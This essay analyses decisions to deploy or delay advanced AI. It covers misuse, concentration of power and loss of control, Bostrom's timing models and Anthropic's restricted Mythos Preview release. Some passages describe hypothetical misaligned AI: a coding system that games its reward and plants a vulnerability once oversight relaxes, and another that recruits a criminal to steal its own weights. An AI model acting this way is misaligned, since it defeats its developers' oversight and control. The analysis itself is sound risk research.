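# Deploying or delaying advanced AI: how misuse, concentration of power and loss of control respond differently

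## What is being decided, and why the dangers are counted separately

Advanced AI means general-purpose systems, such as large language models and the agents built on them, that are near the limit of what anyone can currently build. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the strongest ones. The developer decides how fast to build a stronger model. Once the model exists, the developer, or a government with authority over it, decides who may use the model and when. The company can keep the model for its own staff (internal deployment), give it to chosen users (restricted release), or sell access through a hosted service that it can monitor. It can also publish the model's parameters, called weights, so that anyone can run and modify the model (open-weight release), but it can't take the weights back afterward.

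These decisions usually have to be made before the evidence is available. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries. Acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Several companies faced this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. Whether that was prudent depends on which catastrophe is being considered. The safeguards address novices with bad intentions, but a model that works against its own developer and a developer that uses its model to gain power over everyone else are different problems.

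### Three dangers

Misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause catastrophic harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, gives the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help.

Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a state or the world without effective checks. A ruler today needs soldiers, police and officials who will obey. With autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, he might need far fewer of them, and their refusal to obey would do less to stop him.

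Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of their developers and users, and people can no longer correct or stop them. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical programming system whose training rewards it whenever the company deploys code it wrote. It learns to seek that reward instead of writing good code. Once its developers trust it and relax their checks, it plants a vulnerability that later lets it install code without review. A company could probably still recover from this. The failure becomes catastrophic if the system gains enough access, or enough resources of its own, that nobody can shut it down.

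People who sound equally worried about AI may fear different dangers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, identified eight speakers who saw the danger as human misuse rather than autonomous AI, and seven who feared that concentrated AI power would enable authoritarian control. The two groups would presumably want different responses, but a single probability of catastrophe does not show that difference.

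### Sorting dangers by their remedy

Shah and colleagues group risks by the factors that change the remedy, mainly which actor, if any, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, their broader term for AI knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. They add mistakes, where the system does not know that its action will do harm (for example, an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance), and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

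Misuse and misalignment therefore call for different remedies. The plan against misuse is to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors by protecting the weights from theft, training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, and limiting the riskiest capabilities to vetted customers. The plan against misalignment is to supervise training better and then to treat the finished model like an untrusted employee, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. Both plans include monitoring, but of customers in the first and of the model itself in the second. Vetting customers offers little protection against a misaligned model.

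*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) supports the same separation because loss of control arises within the system, while misuse comes from outside it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the converse case, in which limiting an AI system's autonomy may block one path to catastrophe but still allow misuse, because a model that follows instructions accurately can still help an attacker.

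Concentration of power is hard to place in DeepMind's scheme. Shah and colleagues define misuse as something a user does against the developer's intent. That definition doesn't cover a developer's own leaders using the model to seize power, and they would want a perfectly obedient model. Shah and colleagues class lasting dictatorship as a structural risk, and they leave structural risks out of scope because these often call for new norms or institutions. That limit is reasonable for a technical plan, but a decision about deployment has to account for concentration of power, because restricting a model to a few trusted users to prevent misuse also gives those users an advantage over everyone else. This is the best reason for counting concentration of power separately.

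*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), an earlier and widely read paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, sorts risks by cause. Its categories are malicious use (an intentional cause), an AI race (a structural one), organizational risks (accidents, leaks and thefts) and rogue AIs (a cause internal to the technology). It places both war and economic disruption under the AI race. Armies adopt autonomous weapons because rival armies do, until an accident could escalate before any human steps in. Firms automate work because their competitors do, which could lead to mass unemployment and dependence on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, moves several of these risks to different categories and treats racing as something that amplifies every risk instead of as a category.

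| Danger | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person attacks others with AI's help | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| A small group gains lasting control | Structural risks | Malicious use, through surveillance and censorship | Systemic risks |
| An AI system works against its developers | Misalignment | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |
| People gradually hand decisions to AI | Structural risks | AI race | Systemic risks |
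| War | Mistakes (military use) or structural risks (upset balance of attack and defence) | AI race | Misuse (autonomous weapons) |
| Mass unemployment | No separate entry; inequality under structural risks | AI race | Systemic risks |

The misuse and rogue AI rows hardly change across the table, while the other rows do. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compared many such lists and judged their categories "fairly subjective". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses five categories. For decisions about deployment, it seems most useful to treat war and gradual economic disruption as contributors to the three main dangers. Unemployment can help to concentrate power by weakening the bargaining power of everyone who does not own AI. War can push armies to field systems they do not fully control, though *Non-Great-Power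 Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) presents this as a hypothesis, with thinner evidence than the links from smaller wars to great-power escalation or catastrophic terrorism.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, in which participants saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. On current practices, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 21 percent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18 percent for centralization of power and about 17 percent for misalignment. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the figures fell to 12, 11 and 9 percent. The threshold for catastrophe was fairly low (a financial loss above $100 billion counted), and the power category included unfair distribution of benefits, so these are not estimates of dictatorship or human extinction.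 The three falls are close in size, which is perhaps unsurprising because each expert had to imagine a whole package of measures. The results don't show how any single measure, such as a six-month delay, would affect each danger.

### When the dangers feed one another

The main objection to counting the dangers separately is that they interact. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI may cause several distinct harms, which together may do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. This would happen mainly because the harms weaken society's capacity to respond. Inequality causes unrest and weakens the state. Repeated cyberattacks or disease outbreaks use up money and attention, much as Covid left British hospitals with little to spare. Wealthy people can buy protection from the damage and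 so have less reason to repair it, while disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

Bales describes three routes from there to catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual transfer of society's main decisions to AI, and a deliberate takeover by AI systems. These routes reinforce one another. For example, an AI system working for a ruler who already holds most of the power in a country starts with a great deal of power and would need less skill to take the rest.

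Shorter chains are easy to construct. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one in which a company in a race cuts back on security, someone leaks its model, and a malicious person gets hold of it. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and sets aside cases in which AI strengthens defences or a bad accident prompts good regulation. Even so, the argument rules out adding up separate probabilities as though the dangers were independent. Saeri and colleagues likewise warn that the catastrophes in their survey are probably correlated, and did not estimate the chance that at least one would happen. It is still useful to track the dangers separately rather than as one total, because otherwise we could not notice that a measure against misuse had made a seizure of power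 easier.

### Four things called delay

Pacing slows the growth of capabilities, so stronger models still arrive, but later. A company can do this, for example, by giving capability research a smaller share of its computing power.

A pause in training stops work on stronger models for a time, while existing models stay in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of pause. In the first, a company uses all its computing power to serve customers, so dedicated safety research stops too. In the second, it moves the computing power freed by the pause into safety research.

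A company may also pause deployment by holding back a finished model. Outsiders then cannot misuse the model unless they steal it, but the company's staff can keep using it, including to build its successor. If the model is untrustworthy, it is already a danger inside the company. One of the rules that Gan analyses addresses internal use by requiring a company to do its capability research with an older model, nine months old in an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

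Restricted release delays access for some people but not others. The usual reason is to give defenders a head start, so they can repair weaknesses in critical systems before attackers have the same tool. The chosen users have an advantage over everyone else while the head start lasts.

The effect of a delay also depends on whether one developer delays or all of them do. In a separate model by the same economist, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), companies compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of losing control. When one company slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that the rule would bring. The model's inputs are illustrative, but the difficulty is practical. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed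 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

One company's restraint can do even less to prevent misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when several groups could each publish a model with dangerous biological skills, the least cautious group may determine whether one is published. The relevant measure is therefore marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing models and tools. Withholding a model prevents little misuse if an equally capable one is already free to download.

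### Danger per month and danger per step

Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month and stays there for a year. The twelve monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is

$$1 - e^{-0.12} \approx 0.11,$$

or about 11 percent. It falls a little short of 12 because the later months matter only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

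In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways such danger can build up. State hazard accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. In AI, the condition might be the use of a model that could turn against its developers, with each further month giving it more opportunities. Step hazard comes from moving to a new condition, however long the move takes. Training a stronger model with unknown properties is a step hazard.

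Delay affects state hazard and step hazard differently. Suppose a model carries a state hazard of 1 percent a month, and pacing keeps it in use for two years instead of one before a successor replaces it. The cumulative hazard from that model doubles to 0.24 and the probability of catastrophe rises from 11 to about 21 percent, while the later step to the successor is no safer. A pause in training avoids new step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from the models in use continues. Slowing down therefore looks like a mistake unless people use the extra time to reduce these hazards. In Gan's models, safety research does this by building up knowledge that lowers both kinds of hazard for every later AI model. Gan stresses that it is unknown how much protection a month of this research provides.

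Gan applies this accounting to loss of control, but with some care it can be extended to misuse and concentration of power. The longer a model is in public use, the more opportunity attackers have to misuse it, as with a state hazard, though defenders may be catching up in the meantime. The danger of concentrated power plausibly lasts as long as a small group has a capability that nobody else has, and holding back a finished model can prolong that period.

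Each case below therefore raises three questions: which danger the decision-makers were considering, what exactly they delayed, and what happened to each of the three dangers in the meantime. The last question includes dangers that nobody was considering, because a developer that waits for fear of one catastrophe also changes the world's exposure to the others.

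## Bostrom's timing model: one probability of catastrophe, then three

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate which launch date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be best for people who are already alive. Launch here means full deployment. He is mainly concerned with loss of control, in which a misaligned system kills everyone. He represents this danger by a single probability of catastrophe at launch, which falls while researchers work on safety.

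Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die on the operating table (a step hazard), but each day without surgery also carries a small risk of death, and those risks add up (a state hazard). About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

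### Launch now or never

The first model offers only two options, launching immediately or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left (a life expectancy of 73 minus a median age a little over 30, rounded). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

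$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33 percent. It would rise again to 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good. The general test is

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0},$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the quality of life before and after. Both quality weights have to be positive, so the model has no place for a life that is worse than death. A dictatorship that kept its subjects healthy for centuries would count as a success unless someone lowered $q_1$ to allow for it.

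### How long to wait

The second model adds time. Safety research removes a fixed fraction $g$ of the remaining risk each year, so a starting risk $p_0$ falls to $p_0e^{-rt}$ after $t$ years, with $r=-\ln(1-g)$. Meanwhile people go on dying at the old rate. The expected remaining life of someone alive today is then

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

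The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

If the risk is already below $p^*$, waiting loses more life than it saves. With no safety progress, $r$ is zero and the rule gives the same 97 percent threshold as the first model.

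The waiting times below come from the tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the rule.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
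| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The model favours an early launch when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point, while about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes. The model therefore recommends launching at once, even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, the model recommends waiting until it is very low, which takes less than two years. The recommended wait is longest at intermediate rates, where progress is fast enough to justify waiting but still takes a long time to make the risk low.

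Two refinements concern how people value the extra years. Someone who discounts the future by 3 percent a year cares less about the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring, and so has less reason to hurry. Someone who gets less from each additional year of life is also more cautious. Bostrom models this with the utility function

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $x$ is the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years and $\gamma$ is 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling $x$ then multiplies its value by only about 1.67.

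If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years in the basic model and 11.3 with discounting. It is 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, and then adding diminishing value makes it 8.4. The differences are larger when risk falls by only 1 percent a year, where the same four settings give no wait, 29.1 years, no wait and 4.4 years. Even in the last of these, the more cautious version of the model, launching is optimal at a 48 percent risk of catastrophe.

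### A pause once the system exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so the next model divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until developers have a system capable enough to launch, and the second is a deliberate pause before they deploy it. Bostrom calls such a system AGI (artificial general intelligence) and does not distinguish it sharply from superintelligence.

Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then test the real system under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Until then, they can study only weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. He assumes that risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

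Suppose AGI is five years away, risk falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives, and launching today would carry a 50 percent risk. The best pause after AGI arrives is then 1.3 years, exactly as long as the period of rapid progress. On the model's schedule, about a 20 percent risk remains when the pause ends. The best pause is 9.4 months if the starting risk is 20 percent and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent.

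If developers could also shorten the first phase, the best policy in the model would be to skip all five years of it in the 50 percent case and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", summarizes this reasoning. Skipping the first phase gives up five years of slower safety work, so the risk at launch is about 26 percent instead of 20. For people alive today, avoiding five years of ordinary deaths more than makes up for the added risk.

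The burst of progress is plausible, but the rates are assumptions. The model also assumes that a finished system is harmless until someone launches it, so it cannot escape during testing and the people who control it cannot use it against anyone else. A pause in the model therefore carries none of the dangers of internal deployment.

Bostrom's model includes misuse indirectly, as a rise in the ordinary death rate. He considers that systems just short of AGI might spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones or help to start a major war. In the five-year example, doubling the death rate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 a year cuts the best pause from 2.2 years to 1.3 if the starting risk is 80 percent, and leaves it at 1.3 if the starting risk is 50 percent. To double the death rate, misuse would have to kill an extra 2.5 percent of people every year, or carry a 2.5 percent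 yearly chance of killing everyone. If effective anti-ageing treatments arrived without AGI, the death rate would fall and longer pauses would make sense.

The last model replaces the fixed pause with a policy that responds to test results. The decision-maker doesn't know the system's risk when it first exists, and considers seven values between 1 and 99 percent equally likely. Each time safety work removes another fifth of the remaining risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The decision-maker then updates the seven probabilities and either launches or keeps working. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so a pass does little to tell them apart, but repeated failures expose a very dangerous system.

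With AGI five years away and safety improving by 10 percent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. If AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected utility rises in both cases because the decision-maker can launch early after good results and hold back after bad ones. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. The tests also have to address the right danger, since a test for misalignment provides almost no information about whether the company's leaders would use an obedient system to seize power.

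### How a pause can backfire

Toward the end of the paper, Bostrom points out that nobody can simply choose a launch date, and lists ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, might do harm. At this point the single probability gives way to several distinct dangers, which the list does not try to quantify. Sorted by danger, the clearest examples are these:

| Danger | How a pause could increase it |
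|---|---|
| Misuse | People remain exposed for longer to harmful uses of existing AI, which a more advanced system might have helped to counter. |
| Concentration of power | An exemption for national security moves the work into secret military projects, which raises the risk of an AI-assisted coup. Separately, a government builds a powerful apparatus of control to enforce the pause, and the country becomes more totalitarian. |
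| Loss of control | Development continues underground, or among less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. Military projects may be worse at alignment. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so capabilities jump when it ends. |

Other items on the list are political. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If campaigners fail to get a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to them. Lawmakers may write rules that create paperwork without reducing risk. AI companies may unite against safety researchers, and some campaigners may turn to violence. A push for a pause could draw attention to the strategic value of AI and intensify the race between countries. Countries could cheat on a treaty, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession,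 which would make people more inclined to fight over what they have. He worries too that a temporary pause could become permanent, because those in charge could find a reason to extend it each time it was due to end.

The list is one-sided, as Bostrom partly acknowledges when he mentions that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research. He gives no probabilities for the items, and some of them conflict. For example, a pause that lets work continue elsewhere is unlikely to also become a permanent worldwide ban. The list is better read as a set of questions to ask about a particular proposal.

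Bostrom briefly considers three kinds of pause. In the first, the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself when a rival catches up, though he puts current leads at only a few months. A moratorium imposed by one government could last longer, but it brings a greater risk of militarisation and of a coup by those already in office. An international ban without military exemptions might reduce those two risks, but tight worldwide enforcement would make it more likely that the ban became permanent or that the enforcers gained totalitarian powers.

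Bostrom's preference for the first kind seems too quick. That arrangement may well carry the lowest risk of loss of control, since nobody is rushing, but it also leaves one developer alone with the most capable system for longer, a drawback that isn't reflected in the single probability of catastrophe.

### Splitting one risk into three

A small invented example shows how much this can matter. The numbers come from neither Bostrom nor any other source, and the aim is only to minimise the total probability of catastrophe, ignoring ordinary deaths. Suppose that launching a finished system today carries a 25 percent risk, which falls continuously at a rate of 0.3 a year. Each year of waiting adds 0.5 percentage points of misuse risk from the weaker models already in public use. If the launch comes after $T$ years, the total is

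$$0.25e^{-0.3T}+0.005T.$$

This is lowest when the launch risk is falling exactly as fast as the misuse risk is growing, which happens at

$$T=\frac{\ln 15}{0.3}\approx 9.0\text{ years}.$$

Now suppose that the 25 percent was really two risks. Loss of control accounts for 20 points, and these fall as before. The other 5 points are the risk that whoever controls the system uses it to seize power. Alignment research does nothing to reduce this risk. It grows by 1 point a year, because the holders have longer to entrench themselves while everyone else goes without. The total becomes

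$$0.20e^{-0.3T}+(0.05+0.01T)+0.005T,$$

and the best delay falls by almost half, to

$$T=\frac{\ln 4}{0.3}\approx 4.6\text{ years}.$$

Waiting could also reduce the risk of a seizure of power, if legislatures and courts used the time to set up effective checks on whoever holds the system. If that risk falls by 1 point a year until it reaches zero after five years, the best delay is

$$T=\frac{\ln 12}{0.3}\approx 8.3\text{ years}.$$

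| Assumption | Best delay | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One launch risk | 9.0 years | 1.7%, both together | (included at left) | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Power risk rises | 4.6 years | 5.0% | 9.6% | 2.3% | 16.9% |
| Power risk falls | 8.3 years | 1.7% | 0% | 4.1% | 5.8% |

Suppose the risk of a seizure of power is rising. A planner who trusted the single number and waited nine years would face a total risk of 19.9 percent instead of 16.9 percent, while believing it was only 6.2 percent. Some delay is still worthwhile, since launching immediately carries a 25 percent risk.

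The best delay depends on whether waiting makes the power risk grow or shrink, and how fast, not on the size of that risk at the start. If the risk stayed at 5 percent however long the wait, the best delay would again be 8.3 years. Even an accurate estimate of the total probability of catastrophe doesn't show how the power risk changes with waiting.

Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If the three risks were independent, that chance would be about 16.1 percent rather than 16.9. The example also leaves out the ways one danger can worsen another, such as those Bales describes.

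### When superintelligence protects against other threats

Bostrom cites an earlier and simpler model by Binder (2021), *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which, unlike Bostrom's, is designed to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole. In it, humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from threats such as bioweapons, nuclear war and malicious AI systems. A superintelligence permanently removes these threats if it is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, and kills everyone if it isn't. Waiting improves the odds of alignment but leaves humanity exposed to the other threats in the meantime.

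Let $S(t)$ be the probability that humanity survives until time $t$ without superintelligence, and $p(t)$ the probability that a system launched then would be aligned. Binder maximises the product $S(t)\,p(t)$. The best moment to launch comes when

$$\frac{p'(t)}{p(t)}=\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the yearly extinction risk from other threats. In words, people should wait for as long as a further year improves the odds of alignment, in proportion, by more than the risk of dying out during that year.

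If the other threats carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year and the risk of misalignment falls by 10 percent a year, Binder's rule is to launch when the risk of misalignment is down to about 1 percent. At the same rate of safety progress, the threshold in Bostrom's basic model is 19 percent. The two rules have almost the same form, but the thresholds differ because Bostrom counts every ordinary death during the wait, at 2.5 percent a year, while Binder counts only the extinction of humanity. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait is 9.4 years in Bostrom's model and nearly four decades in Binder's.

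Binder also notes that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and so will accept more risk. By the same rule, a government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of about 9 percent. A new safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity. If it cut the risk of misalignment from 15 percent to 8 percent and everyone could use it, that government would launch even though humanity would do better to wait.

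This model is an improvement because it gives misuse a different role from loss of control. Misuse counts as a background threat and favours an earlier launch, while misalignment favours a later one. But an earlier launch helps only if the new system defends people against misuse, and Binder assumes that an aligned system does so perfectly. The model leaves out concentration of power. It counts any aligned system as a complete success, regardless of whose intentions the system follows.

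### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism of Bostrom concerns his decision to count only people alive now. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that the far future matters. Human extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and the model does not count this as a loss. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, but concludes that it roughly cancels out because the old care about the young and the young about the old. Häggström points out that this covers only relatives who already exist.

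The restriction has a large effect on the results. One reader tested it by supposing that people had a modest concern for future people and would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch in the basic model comes after about 9 years, with a 32 percent risk of catastrophe and a life expectancy of 774 years. Giving up a tenth of those years would more than double the wait, to about 22 years, and halve the risk to 16 percent.

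In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the restricted view as a whole. He considers it one component of a more plausible view, and thinks it is worth studying on its own because ethics is complicated. He had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising the risk of extinction, but says he may never write it. He also argues that voters and governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. That is true, but they may still care about human extinction.

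Another reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. In the first model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that trade monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about the future should arguably prefer it to a 97 percent chance of extinction, because it guarantees survivors who could have descendants.

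Bostrom answered that the first model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same. The deal would also produce extreme inequality between those who lived and those who died, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. These are reasonable grounds for treating the two cases differently. But they all rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out, so they are also reasons to give the model less weight when its results favor a launch. The reader pointed out that the later models face the same objection with smaller numbers.

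Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures well-being and largely ignores what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would reject the idea of accepting some chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a launch should require informed consent, at least from a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

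The surgery comparison is weakest on this point, because a patient decides about his own operation, while a launch would affect everyone at once, and people's interests differ. Bostrom explains that someone who is old or seriously ill has little time left to lose and should want an early launch, while a healthy young person can wait for the risk to fall. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained that the analysis replaces the patient's decision with a utilitarian planner's. Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that in practice the outcome will probably depend on processes that are far from ideal.

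Häggström and Kulveit both expect people to use the paper to justify going faster and, when challenged, to fall back on its narrow assumptions. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that this was plausible. Bostrom states in the paper that it supports no particular policy, but a slogan is easier to repeat than a list of assumptions. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the economics blog Marginal Revolution introduced the paper by quoting its abstract. The abstract mentions the restriction to existing people in the technical phrase "person-affecting stance", which few readers outside philosophy would recognise as leaving out every future generation.

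## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted release and cyber misuse

Bostrom's models represent misuse only as a higher death rate while deployment is delayed. Misuse was the main concern in April 2026, when Anthropic had finished Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. The company gave early access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and did not release the model to the public.

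OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2019, when it published only a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce disinformation and spam. It then published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous was much more concrete.

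### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One vulnerability, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it also produced several dozen other findings and cost less than $20,000 in total.

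Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers' models will probably gain it too as they get better at coding.

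*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. That may be partly right, since Carlini and colleagues themselves report that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. But Anthropic was more worried about the model's skill at building exploits, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe as a primary motive for the restricted release. Outsiders largely agree about that skill. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploit development. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

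### Who received access, and for how long

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave these partners and more than 40 other organisations access to the model for defensive work. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

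On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

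Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, that it had held the model back because no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On June 9, nine weeks after the restricted release, it decided that it now had them and launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Separate AI systems screen requests to Fable 5 and send any related to cybersecurity to an older, weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model without those cyber safeguards, only to the partners.

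A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed such safeguards. They may have been nearly finished, and there was some outside evidence that they worked. Anthropic reports that testers in a public bounty found no general way around them in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress toward one in a brief trial. The public waited nine weeks for most of the model's abilities, and its full cyber abilities remained restricted. As of November 2026, organisations could apply for access to the latest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, through a verification programme.

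Restricting access did little to reduce the risk of loss of control, since Mythos Preview was already running inside Anthropic and at its partners. Mythos 5 showed low levels of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests, but the decision to restrict access was based on concern about misuse.

### The race between repair and diffusion

Attackers can use the same search to break into software that programmers use to find flaws and fix them. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier tools that test programs with random input, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short run. A delay lowers misuse only if defenders use the time to fix flaws, because otherwise attackers find the same flaws a few months later.

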